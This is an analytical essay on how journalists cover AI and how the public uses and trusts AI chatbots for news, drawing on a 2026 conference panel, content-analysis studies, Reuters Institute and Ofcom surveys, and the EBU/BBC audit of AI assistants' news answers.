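The first panel at the March 2026 conference discussed AI as a subject for reporters rather than a tool, and the three journalists on it thought much of the coverage was poor. They were Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that funds reporting; Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London; and Akshat Rathi, a climate reporter at Bloomberg. Well before ChatGPT, researchers were counting the topics of AI stories and the people quoted in them, so some of what the panel said can be tested against evidence.

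### The panel's complaints and remedies

McIntyre said that jargon and mystification put off reporters who aren't specialists, and help technology companies more than readers. Kao agreed, and said many stories that make AI seem scary and complicated are "big tech narratives". She also complained that journalists write about "AI" without explaining what they mean. The term covers chatbots, software that reads X-rays and the systems that rank posts on social media, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

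Rathi called it "a real red flag" that many stories about AI cite no experts. Kao added that newspapers report what companies say will happen but often don't check later whether it happened.

Rathi cites climate reporting as a warning. Technology companies once promised to reach net zero by 2030 and run their data centres on renewable energy, but they have since stepped back from those commitments, and in some cases reversed them, while turning to AI. A newspaper that covered only the promises would have missed the more important story. Rathi wants reporters to ask what trade-offs come with AI's benefits, and to work with colleagues on other desks, as Bloomberg's climate reporters do. Working with other desks could also help with the jargon, since a health reporter knows what to ask about a hospital's new software even if they can't explain how it works.

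Companies publish little about their AI systems, so McIntyre's investigations depend on slowly building sources. She often starts with the lowest-paid workers, such as content moderators and the data labellers who mark up the examples that models learn from. Other reporters tend to overlook these workers, who may also be more willing to talk than their better-paid colleagues. Moderators and labellers can describe working conditions and the material that goes into a model, but they are less likely to know what the finished product can do. Kao recommended working with researchers at universities and think tanks to find that out. She also suggested that reporters compare methods and follow up on old announcements.

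### The charge that industry leads the coverage

Researchers can check such complaints with content analysis. They collect a defined set of articles, classify them by topic, source or tone according to fixed rules, and count the results. The counts can show how often journalists quote companies, but not whether the journalists believed them too easily.

The Reuters Institute made a similar criticism in 2018, when Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate*. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk, according to the Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). The products ranged from running shoes to brain preservation. Right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and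 geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised ethics and discrimination.

The study's best-known figure is that 33% of either articles or individual sources came from industry, nearly twice as much as from academia. The Oxford Martin School describes the figure as a share of articles, but Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, describes it as a share of individual sources. Nielsen's description is more likely to be right because Nielsen worked on the study.

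Many technologists complain that news coverage of AI is sensational or too negative. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, once called it "sensationalised crap", and others privately told Nielsen, then the Institute's director, that it was relentlessly negative and dominated by killer robots. Nielsen agreed that such stories exist but said they are not typical. He cited a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage with an economic focus, and a Canadian study that found very few critical voices in established media.

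The same newspaper could both exaggerate AI's benefits and dramatise its risks. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* argues that headlines about AI replacing creative workers or thinking for itself do both, while obscuring the harm that existing systems do. A company can benefit from either kind of headline, because a product that might end civilisation also sounds powerful.

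### Whom reporters quote

Later studies found scientists playing a bigger role in AI coverage than the 2018 study did. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) examined newspapers in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States from the two years before ChatGPT's launch. Business and scientific voices were both prominent. The positions in the coverage were mostly favourable to AI and ethics received little attention, so quoting more scientists doesn't guarantee more criticism.

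One reason may be that scientists often build the systems they talk about. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. An expert from outside business appeared in 134 of them (64%), so Rathi's complaint about missing experts doesn't fit these newspapers well. But the researchers also recorded whether the people quoted had a stake in the product under discussion, and they counted university scientists who were developing the product as having one.

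In a quarter of the articles, everyone quoted had such a stake, and 71% of those articles focused mainly on AI's benefits. The share was 46% among articles that also quoted people without a stake, and 12% among articles that quoted nobody with one.

These figures fit the panel's view that companies influence the stories they appear in, but sources may not fully explain them. A reporter writing up a successful product will naturally call its makers, while a columnist attacking AI may call nobody, and the 12% includes articles with no sources. The *New York Times* also emphasised drawbacks in 38% of the articles that quoted only a product's makers, compared with 7% at the *Wall Street Journal*.

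The best evidence on the experts quoted in AI coverage since ChatGPT's release comes from Germany. For *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues collected 905 articles about text-generating AI published by ten newspapers and magazines between November 2022 and April 2024. Of the 1,247 speakers quoted, 30% came from business and another 30% from science, so industry didn't dominate by that count.

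The researchers then looked at what kind of expertise each speaker had. The largest group of experts, 41%, could build AI systems, and most of them worked for AI or software companies. Another 25% discussed ethics and social consequences. Only 20%, or 150 speakers, studied how the technology works or what its limits are, and nearly all of these were scientists. Even if each of them appeared in a different article, five articles out of six had no such person. About a quarter of the articles quoted nobody on the subject at all. (A second coder agreed only moderately well with the first on who counted as which kind of expert, so the exact shares are tentative.)

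The panel was therefore right about experts who could judge from their own research whether a company's description of its chatbot was accurate. German readers heard from many professors, but few of them could do this.

Chief executives remain the most prominent group in more recent coverage. CARMA, a company that measures media coverage for public relations clients, analysed 12,000 articles from 500 major outlets in 2025. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) puts chief executives at 43% of the leading groups of commentators, but they featured in just over one in ten articles, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*.

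### How positive the coverage is

For *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) read 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies. They rated 47% as positive, 32% as neutral and 21% as negative, based on headlines and subheadings. Trade press coverage was the most positive, with 54% of articles rated positive and 11% negative, while national media coverage was 38% positive and 34% negative. A third of the articles were mainly about companies' strategies and market position.

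Some of the negative articles didn't criticise AI. The researchers' example of a negative headline is about the construction industry losing money by missing out on robots. Only 27 of the 498 articles were about companies that made little or no use of AI, but the researchers rated 78% of those as negative, which is about 21 articles, or a fifth of all the negative ones. Some of these may have been critical of AI, but others probably criticised companies for falling behind, so the 21% of articles rated negative likely overstates criticism of the technology.

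Vestergaard and colleagues recommend that journalists test in practice whether AI does what is promised, and report more on barriers and on companies that don't use AI. Kao similarly advises following up on announcements. None of these studies measures how often newspapers follow up. A researcher could take 100 announcements from 2024 and search for later articles on what happened.

Tone also varies by region. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two language models to judge 8,924 English-language articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. In North America, 33% of articles were negative, compared with 13–15% elsewhere. North American articles also drew cautionary lessons more often, for example about risk, greed or bias.

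Piper and Pearman then ran the same test on 4,000 articles that mentioned AI in passing or matched the search by accident, such as stories about Air India. In North America, 41% of these were negative, compared with between 15% and 25% in the other regions. All four figures were higher than those for articles about AI, so journalists were less negative about AI than about the other subjects in the sample. North American newspapers may seem negative about AI mainly because they are negative in general. In China, the state owns much of the English-language press and has its own reasons to favour positive coverage.

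Differences in general tone explained most, but not all, of North America's extra caution. The gap in cautionary lessons shrank from 15 percentage points to 5 once the researchers accounted for each article's tone. That adjustment may remove too much of the gap, because an article that warns about AI will often count as negative for that reason.

Coverage has since become more critical. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) reports CARMA's figures for the first half of 2026, based on 6,006 articles. Negative coverage rose from 13% to 28%, and positive coverage fell from 57% to 47%. CARMA added eight countries or territories between the two reports, which could account for some of the change, but probably not for the doubling of negative coverage. Sanchis attributes the increase to stories about warfare, cybercrime, lawsuits and jobs.

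| Study | Coverage | Period | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US newspapers | July 2021 to June 2022 | 37% |
| Piper and Pearman | North American outlets | January 2022 to September 2024 | 33% |
| Piper and Pearman | Outlets in China, India and the Middle East | January 2022 to September 2024 | 13–15% |
| Vestergaard and colleagues | Danish media on AI in companies | 2025 | 21% |
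| CARMA | Major outlets in 37 markets | 2025 | 13% |
| Sanchis | Major outlets in 45 markets | January to June 2026 | 28% |

The rows don't form a trend, because the researchers covered different outlets and judged tone in different ways. Only the two CARMA figures come from the same series.

The news media do raise Rathi's question about environmental costs, but not often. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis based on 300 American newspaper articles, lists environmental impact among eight recurring themes. But environmental concerns made up only about 4% of the objections to AI that CARMA counted in early 2026, compared with 13% for job losses.

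There is less evidence on mystification. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* examined 18,032 articles from 2022 to 2024 for language that credits AI with a human-like mind. Such language was present but not dominant, and it varied more between outlets than between regions. It is only part of the mystification McIntyre described, since an article can be full of jargon without saying that a chatbot "thinks". The studies also don't count how often journalists leave "AI" undefined.

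### When sceptical stories go unchecked

Reporters who take the panel's advice too far could wrongly treat doubt about AI as a sign of good journalism. In August 2025, many news outlets reported, citing an MIT study, that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, checked the report and found that the figure was wrong. Of the organisations surveyed, 60% had looked into custom AI tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into use successfully. About a quarter of the pilots had therefore succeeded, and most of the supposed failures were companies that had never run a pilot.

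A tool counted as a success only if it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profits within six months. The figures also left out ordinary chatbots, which staff at more than 90% of the companies used regularly for work. "AI" in the headlines meant one kind of AI, but readers could easily take it to mean all kinds, which is the problem Kao described.

Wiblin's corrected figure is weak too. The results appear to come from 52 interviews, which would mean about ten companies with pilots and two or three successes. One more or one fewer success would change the success rate by about ten percentage points. The study can't show that AI pilots usually fail, or that a quarter of them succeed.

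The report came from people who were also developing or selling the kind of AI system it recommended as the solution. Its gloomy finding was therefore also an industry narrative, though it sounded like criticism of the industry. When the story spread, readers had to fill in a form to request the report. An independent expert with a copy could have found the error in a few minutes.

An accurate sceptical story can also leave readers unprepared for what comes next. Vicsek and colleagues found that disappointment with AI was more common than hype in the articles they studied, and that over half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings. Some advised readers to expect gradual change. The last of these articles appeared in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. They may have described the AI systems of the time correctly, but they were a poor guide to the following year.

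### An argument about progress, nine months later

The conference's panel on society had a similar argument about the future. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute warned policymakers not to underestimate the consequences of falling behind, because "exponential functions are quite scary". Something grows exponentially if it keeps multiplying by the same factor, such as by doubling every year. Max Kasy, an economist at Oxford, replied that generative AI had improved because of more data and computing power, not because it had become smarter. He thought "anything like an exponential explosion" was unlikely with current methods.

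AI has advanced very quickly since then. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the website LessWrong, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics, including this one, were resolved in six months during a wave of AI results.

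AI has also progressed outside mathematics. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn found that how efficiently AI uses computing power in research experiments had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

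A quantity that doubles every three months is growing exponentially while the doubling lasts, so McBride's premise has held up better than Kasy's doubt. Kasy may still be right that data and computing power explain the gains, but that wouldn't make a proof any less valid. A reporter who quoted only Kasy in March would have followed Rathi's advice to consult an expert and still led readers to expect too little. Fast progress doesn't prove McBride's conclusion, however, because what a country loses by waiting also depends on how easily it can buy or copy the technology later, and on what goes wrong for countries that hurry.

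### Who decides what counts as a risk

Natali Helberger, a professor of law and digital technology at the University of Amsterdam, told the same panel that AI companies have the "epistemic authority" to decide what counts as a risk. She meant that everyone else relies on their judgement, and that the communities AI affects have no role in assessing the risks. Kasy wanted those communities to have more say. He argued that the important question is who controls the machine, not whether humans will lose control of it, and expected investors to try to recoup their money through advertising, warfare and surveillance. McBride doubted that regulation would be effective.

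Journalists can't settle this dispute, but they unintentionally take a side if they present a company's list of risks as complete. Suppose a company tests its recruitment software for security flaws and announces that it is safe. The tests may be sound and still not show whether the software rejects older applicants, a risk those applicants might have ranked first. A reporter can ask who chose the tests, who ran them and whom they left out, and can ask the same questions of a government or a campaign group.

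Carina Prunkl of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI raised the risk that anyone can download an open model and modify it to remove its safeguards. A company's own assessment can easily miss this risk, because testing the original version gives little assurance about modified copies. Kasy's question about who controls the machine also becomes harder to answer, because the company that built it no longer controls it.

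## Surveys of the public on AI and news

In 2026 the Reuters Institute published two large surveys on how people use AI to get news. The *Digital News Report 2026*, with fieldwork at the start of the year, has a chapter on chatbots. For the *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, by Felix Simon, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen and Richard Fletcher, YouGov questioned about 2,000 people in each of nine countries between 14 August and 28 September. Figures for trust in chatbot news range from 20% to 72% across the two surveys, and their findings seem to conflict on whether trust matters to the people who use it. Most of these differences come from who answered and what the researchers asked.

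For the nine-country survey, YouGov added education to the quotas it had set in 2025, which should reduce the online panel's bias towards more educated people. The researchers used ChatGPT and Claude models to help with analysis and drafting, and people reviewed the results.

### Weekly use and what it is for

In the six countries surveyed in all three years, the share of people who use a standalone AI tool every week has almost tripled.

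| Share of people in the six countries | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI weekly | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Use it daily | 7% | 16% | 28% |
| Used it to get information in the past week | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| Used it to get news in the past week | 3% | 6% | 9% |

(The 38% may be an average for all nine countries, because Simon describes it only as a figure "across countries".)

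Weekly use grew by 16 percentage points between the first two surveys and by 17 between the next two, so it is rising at a steady rate. The latest rise works out to about 15 points a year, because the 2025 fieldwork ended in mid-July and the 2026 fieldwork started in mid-August. Even so, Simon says AI has spread more quickly than smartphones or the internet did, at least in the United States.

People who use AI are also using it more often. In 2024, about 39% of weekly users were daily users (7 out of 18), and by 2026, 55% were (28 out of 51). ChatGPT remains the most popular tool, and its weekly use rose from 22% to 34% in a year, but the average weekly user now uses about two systems.

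Use of AI for news has also tripled, mainly because more people use chatbots. The share of weekly users who got news from AI barely changed, from 17% in 2024 to 18% in both 2025 and 2026. Use of AI to get information has grown faster than AI use as a whole, rising from about 61% of weekly users to about 75%.

The 9% figure probably underestimates how many people get journalism through AI, because the distinction between news and information is unclear and respondents made it themselves. In the six countries, 24% had used AI in the past week to research a topic, 20% to get advice and 18% to answer factual questions. Someone who asks a chatbot why petrol has become more expensive may count that as a factual question rather than news, even if the answer comes from last week's newspapers.

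Use is higher among younger people and those with more education, higher incomes or professional jobs. Some 18% of respondents have paid access to an AI tool, the same share as for news. Many of the others use free versions, which may be less capable. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, Simon connects this with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's argument that people with different amounts of exposure to AI increasingly disagree about what it can do. This also makes the opinion figures harder to interpret, since two people who rate "AI" for reliability may have very different products in mind.

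AI agents, which news executives predicted would have a large effect, have not yet caught on in the same way. Among respondents, 67% had not used one in the past week, 14% had used one for a real task and 13% had tried one as an experiment.

### Meeting AI without looking for it

More people see AI answers in a search engine than open a chatbot. In the nine countries, 57% said they had seen or engaged with an AI search summary in the past week. Researchers call this incidental exposure, because people come across the AI output while using a service for another purpose. A quarter of respondents had come across AI summaries on their devices, and 21% had done so on social media or in messaging apps.

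News organisations also expose people to AI. Almost half of respondents (49%) had encountered an AI feature on a news site or app, 24% had seen a label saying that AI had helped make the content, and 20% had seen an AI summary in bullet points. Only 9% went to an AI tool for news, so a newspaper that adds AI bullet points to its articles is showing AI output to many people who didn't ask for it.

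Some people will have missed that AI wrote the answer they read, while others may have mistaken an ordinary website extract for an AI summary. The first error lowers the 57% figure and the second raises it, and a survey can't show which effect is larger. People who see a summary also don't necessarily rely on it. In the 2025 survey, Simon and colleagues found that trust in AI search answers was moderate and conditional.

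People who use AI for information say they now use other sources less, and the reported drop is larger for search engines than for news. But they are recalling how their habits changed, which is harder than recalling what they did last week.

### What people ask chatbots about the news

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), the chapter in the *Digital News Report*, covers many more countries. It reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that only 1% call AI their main source of news. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and from Southern and Eastern Europe.

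The 10% is close to the 9% in the six-country trend, but the two figures cover different sets of countries at different times. Five of the six countries are rich democracies, and most of the growth in the *Digital News Report* happened elsewhere. The six-country figure reached 9% by late summer, about seven months after the larger survey.

In the youngest age group, 17% use chatbots for news, compared with 5% in the oldest. Among the heaviest news consumers, whom the Institute calls news lovers, 18% do, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. People at the political extremes also use chatbots for news more than average (16% on the far left and 15% on the far right), probably because they are more interested in news. So far, chatbots mostly serve people who already follow the news, and there is little sign that they bring back people who had given up on it.

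The Reuters Institute asked people in 45 markets who use chatbots for news what they do with them:

| Use | Share of those who use chatbots for news |
|---|---|
| Ask a follow-up question | 42% |
| Get the latest news | 35% |
| Summarise news | 34% |
| Assess whether a news source is reliable | 33% |
| Make news easier to understand | 30% |

Asking follow-up questions was the most common use of chatbots for news in 33 of the 45 markets. A newspaper article can't answer such questions, so this use adds to what publishers already do. Getting the latest news was the most common use in Taiwan and South Korea, where many people are used to news aggregators. Summaries came first in Britain and Canada, and making news easier to understand came first in Austria.

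The 33% who ask about reliability are a share of the people who use chatbots for news, who are themselves about a tenth of the population. That is roughly 3% of everyone, or about 66 people in a national sample of 2,000. Their questions are about sources, such as whether a website is trustworthy, and not necessarily about whether a particular claim is true. The figure can't show how many people use chatbots instead of fact-checkers.

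Asking AI about sources ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. People in such places may have no trusted outlet to tell them which others are reliable. The Institute adds that publishers are badly placed to offer this service themselves, since readers may doubt that a newspaper can judge its own work fairly.

### How often people click through to the source

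Publishers want to know whether people who read a chatbot's answer then visit the site that did the reporting. The Reuters Institute asked people in 27 markets how often they click through to the original source. Of all respondents, 4% said they always or often do so from chatbots, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media.

In those markets, 9% of people use chatbots for news and 4% always or often click through, so the click-through rate among users is about 44% (4 divided by 9). The 4% figure is much lower because it is a share of all respondents, including those who don't use chatbots for news. Because both percentages are rounded, the true rate among users could be anywhere between 37% and 53%.

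The same sum for search needs the share of people who use search engines for news, which the chapter's text doesn't state for these 27 markets. It is still possible to work out what that share would imply:

| If this share of people used search for news | This share of them would always or often click through |
|---|---|
| 30% | 63% |
| 43% | 44% |
| 60% | 32% |

Search users are more likely than chatbot users to click through to the source only if fewer than about 43% of people get news through search. For social media, the threshold is about 38%. The gap between 4% and 19% mostly reflects how few people use chatbots for news, and it doesn't show which tool is more likely to lead a given reader to the source.

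Differences between countries need the same care. In Britain, 1% of people always or often click through from chatbots, compared with 3% in Spain, 4% in Argentina and 8% in South Korea. The South Korean figure may be higher because people there click more often, or because more of them use chatbots for news. Both are probably true, since the chapter reports that South Korea has above-average use, concentrated among especially engaged people.

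The 44% may also fall as chatbots spread. Today's users are unusually interested in news, which presumably makes them more willing to open an article than someone who just wants a quick answer. If later users care less about news, the rate could drop even if the chatbots and the early users don't change.

A bigger problem is that these are self-reports. People may exaggerate how often they check a source, and "often" is vague. The 44% who say they click always or often might open a source after only one answer in five. If nobody else ever clicks and everyone asks the same number of questions, fewer than 9 answers in 100 would lead to a visit. Publishers' traffic data would reflect that much lower rate.

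Counts of actual visits, such as Chartbeat's, are much better evidence of the effect on publishers than the survey is. The survey is more useful for comparing platforms, because people probably exaggerate how often they click from search and social media too. This comparison still assumes that they exaggerate by the same amount on every platform.

The search figures also partly reflect AI summaries, because some people who describe how often they click from Google are thinking of pages with a summary at the top. Google restricts its AI Overviews for breaking news, often showing a row of articles instead, but it shows Overviews for background questions about the same events. In March 2026 the feature was available in every market in the survey except France. These details come partly from Google's own documentation, and Google is the report's main sponsor, so an independent test of which news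 searches produce a summary would be useful.

The chapter also finds that the most common reason for clicking, on every platform, is wanting more detail. Chatbot users who click give this reason less often (51%) than search users (59%) or social media users (60%), and are more likely to say they want to verify the news or find out about the source. The Institute suggests that chatbot users may be slightly more satisfied with the amount of information they already have. That seems plausible, although these percentages exclude the most satisfied users, who would not have clicked at all.

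If doubt drives more of the clicks from chatbots, a publisher's reputation may matter more for those clicks than a headline that promises further detail. A more accurate chatbot could then also send publishers fewer readers, since people would have less to check.

### Why trust is 20%, 44% and 72%

The *Digital News Report* found that 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots. The share is 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. In the nine-country survey, 72% of those who used AI for news trusted the answers.

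The figures of 20% and 44% are consistent because the 20% is an average across users and non-users. It is close to the non-users' 17% because there are many more of them. If users make up 11% of the sample, the average is 0.11 × 44 + 0.89 × 17, or about 20. Far more than 11% of people use chatbots for some purpose, so "users" here almost certainly means people who use them for news.

The figures for these two groups differ by 28 points, though both groups use AI for news. The *Digital News Report* figure is about news from AI chatbots as a category, while Simon's 72% is about the answers people got themselves. A person can be happy with what a chatbot told them about the budget and still doubt chatbots as a source of news, especially after hearing about mistakes other people have run into. Agreement was similar for factual questions (75%) and advice (76%), so the 72% may reflect satisfaction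 with AI in general more than a judgement about news.

Most of the 48 markets in the *Digital News Report* were not in the nine-country survey, and the fieldwork was about seven months earlier. Models improved in that time, and people who tried AI for news and disliked it may have stopped, which would leave a more trusting group of users. A small difference in the answer options could matter too. Simon notes that many people have no clear or strong view about whether AI output is trustworthy. Many of them will choose a comfortable middle option if the question offers one.

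The wording is probably the largest cause, but only a survey that asked the same people both questions could confirm it. Thurman and colleagues asked two questions about the same behaviour and got answers 22 points apart, so a 28-point gap between two different questions about trust is not very surprising.

The 20% figure is more useful to an editor who wants to know how the public sees chatbot news. The 72% figure better reflects the experience of people who already rely on it, though they are a small group. If 9% of people use AI for news and 72% of them trust the answers, then about 6% of the population both uses and trusts it. None of these figures shows whether the answers deserve trust, which can only be determined by testing the answers themselves.

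### Trust or convenience

The *Digital News Report* also found that in markets where more people trust chatbots for news, more people use them. This link is considerably stronger than for social media, as measured by R², the share of the variation between markets that a straight-line fit accounts for. Individuals who trust chatbots are also several times more likely to use them for news.

By contrast, Simon reports that trust isn't central to why people rely on AI. In the nine-country survey, 64% of users chose faster or easier answers as a reason, 56% liked being able to interact in ordinary language, and only 21% said that AI gave them more reliable information than other sources. (Simon's article calls convenience the main reason for 64%, but as 64 and 56 add up to more than 100, people must have been able to choose several.)

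Both findings can be true because one comes from comparing users with non-users and the other from asking users for their reasons. People who distrust chatbots may avoid them, even if trust isn't what attracts everyone else.

The figures in the *Digital News Report* fit this fairly well. Out of 1,000 people, about 100 use chatbots for news, and 44 of them trust chatbot news. Of the 900 who don't use chatbots for news, 17%, or 153 people, also trust it. That makes 197 people who trust chatbot news, 22% of whom use it. Of the 803 who don't express trust, 7% use it. People who trust chatbot news are therefore about three times as likely to use it, but most of them don't, and over half of the users don't express trust in it.

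The 21% can also leave out people who trust AI, because choosing that reason meant thinking AI *more* reliable than other sources. Someone who considers a chatbot and the BBC equally reliable, and uses the chatbot because it is quicker, wouldn't count towards the figure.

Speed is less dominant in the *Digital News Report*, where 42% of people who use chatbots for news wanted more depth or explanation and 39% said AI was faster than other ways of getting news. The report also found that 36% used it to summarise complicated stories, 35% liked feeling that they could get an answer to any question, and 33% wanted news translated into their preferred language. Some of the difference comes from the lists of options, because "faster or easier" combines several attractions that the *Digital News Report* offered separately and so was bound to attract more people than speed alone.

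It is harder to say whether trust leads to use. The Institute suggests that trust matters more for chatbots than for social media, because people choose to open chatbots but often come across news on social media by accident. That makes sense, but use could also create trust, as people try a chatbot out of curiosity and find that it seems to work. Differences between the national samples could also strengthen the pattern across markets. For example, the younger English-speakers in the Indian sample may be keener on chatbots and more trusting of them than the rest of the country.

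Some evidence suggests that knowing more about AI makes people more careful with it. The nine-country survey tested AI literacy with 52 true-or-false statements, though each person answered only a selection to keep the questionnaire short. People with higher scores were more aware of AI tools. But among people who were equally aware of them, those with higher scores used and trusted AI slightly less. The Reuters Institute's researchers attribute this to knowledge of AI's limitations.

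### The comfort gap

People are much less comfortable with AI-made news than with using AI to find information. In the nine-country survey, 12% were very or somewhat comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 19% with AI-made news that had some human oversight, and 67% with news made by humans. The comfort gap, which is the difference between comfort with human-made news and comfort with AI-made news, is 55 points for news made entirely by AI and 48 points when a person oversees it.

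Human oversight adds only 7 points, which is more than the survey's noise but a small gain from the safeguard most newsrooms rely on. Some people may doubt that the person really checks. Others may want journalists to do the work with help from AI, rather than check what AI produces. The 2025 report supports the second explanation, because people in that survey favoured human-led work and were more accepting of AI for tasks behind the scenes, such as editing and translation, which are close to the ways British journalists most often use it. The public therefore objects to less of what newsrooms do with AI than the 12% might suggest.

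According to Abu-Fadel, people in every country surveyed preferred human involvement, and they were especially uncomfortable with AI in commentary and opinion. This discomfort is understandable, since a column, unlike a football result, is worth reading partly because somebody holds the opinion and has to defend it.

Coats (2026) points out in *Audiences Still Want Humans Behind the News, Reuters Finds* that the share of people comfortable with AI-made news has stayed at 12% since 2024. This stability is more striking than the low figure, because weekly use of AI in the six countries rose from 18% to 51% over the same period. If using AI made people more comfortable with AI-made news, the share should have risen. For example, if 20% of weekly users and 10% of everyone else were comfortable with it, the growth in use alone would have raised the total from about 12% to about 15%.

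Comfort didn't rise, perhaps because users are hardly more comfortable than non-users. Or recent users may like AI less than early enthusiasts do, which would lower the average for users. Comfort could also have fallen within both groups as people heard more about errors and fakes. Researchers would need to follow the same people over several years to test these explanations.

Two years of survey figures make it hard to believe that the public will simply get used to AI-made news, as some publishers may be counting on it to do. Attitudes could still shift once people have read more AI-assisted articles and know that they have.

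People expect AI to make news cheaper to produce, but less transparent and less trustworthy. Respondents were optimistic about the use of AI in healthcare and by scientists and AI companies, but pessimistic about its use by governments, politicians, social media and the news media. The researchers divided trust in an organisation into its ability, intentions and honesty, and found that perceived dishonesty accounted for much of the pessimism.

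This suggests that better technology won't close the gap by itself, because readers may worry that a newspaper will use even a more accurate model to save money and not tell them. Dislike of the news media can't explain the whole gap, though, since 67% are comfortable with news made by people, presumably at the same organisations. Readers seem more suspicious of what publishers would do with AI than of publishers or AI alone.

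Only 12% of the public is comfortable with AI-written news, while 72% of people who use AI for news trust the answers they get. These figures are compatible, partly because AI news users are only about one person in eleven, so their views barely affect the national average. A chatbot's answer also differs from an AI-written article, because the user asked for it, can ask follow-up questions, and may assume that journalists did the original reporting. Someone could reasonably want a chatbot to find news for them but still want humans to produce it.

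All of these people were judging a description rather than an actual article. When asked about "news made entirely by AI", one person may picture a fake website and another an automated weather report. Experiments are needed to find out how they react to a real article, with or without a label.

### Ofcom's monthly figures for Britain

The British regulator Ofcom also asked about AI in its yearly survey of news habits, published on 15 September 2026. In *英调查：约五分之一英国成年人使用AI获取新闻*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Zhang (2026) reports that 21% of British adults had used an AI app or service to get news in the past month, and 13% had used ChatGPT for this. Such use was more common among younger people and wealthier households, as in the Institute's surveys.

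Ofcom's 21% is more than double the Institute's 9% and 10%, but Ofcom asked about the past month and the Institute about the past week, so the results could describe the same habits. For example, if 5% of people use AI for news every week and another 16% do so in one week out of four, a survey about the past week will find 9% (5 plus a quarter of 16) and a survey about the past month will find 21%.

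That split is invented, but if it is roughly right, most people who get news from AI do it only now and then. The comparison is also inexact because the Institute's figures are averages for several countries, and "AI app or service" may cover more than a standalone chatbot. The 21% is better compared with Ofcom's other monthly figures. In the same month, 60% of British adults got news through social media or video platforms, and 80% saw or heard BBC news by some route.

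Ofcom also found that 56% of adults trust news less if AI wrote it than if a person did. This figure is close to the Institute's 55-point comfort gap, but Ofcom's is the share of people who gave that answer in a direct comparison. The Institute's is the difference between two separate percentages, so it doesn't show how many individuals prefer human-made news. The other 44% in Ofcom's survey trust AI-written news as much or more, or don't know. That is far more than the 12% who are comfortable with it, but some of the 44% may distrust both kinds equally.

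## Experiments and audits of AI-made news and answers

In the Reuters Institute's nine-country survey, 72% of people who used AI for news trusted the answers they got. Several groups of journalists and researchers have checked whether such answers deserve that trust.

### The broadcasters' audit of 2025

The BBC organised one of the largest checks with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the EBU published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They based the questions on real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

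A team of 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added a slant the source didn't have. They rated each point as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
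|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The 45% includes many answers that weren't necessarily false but failed on sourcing, for example because the linked page didn't support the claim or there was no link. Gemini's frequent sourcing failures raised the overall figure, which is about 34% for the other three assistants together. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, ranging from 18% to 22% across the four assistants.

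Many of the factual errors came from old information. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave at least one broadcaster an answer naming Francis as the current pope weeks after he died, and one such Copilot answer also included the date of his death. In an answer about bird flu, Copilot cited a 2006 BBC article for its claim that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it, and some of the quotations appear to be invented.

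The broadcasters began each question by asking the assistant to use their own journalism where possible, which few members of the public would do. Those that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks for the test. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. The journalists didn't rate any human-written answers, so nobody knows how many of those would have failed for lack of context.

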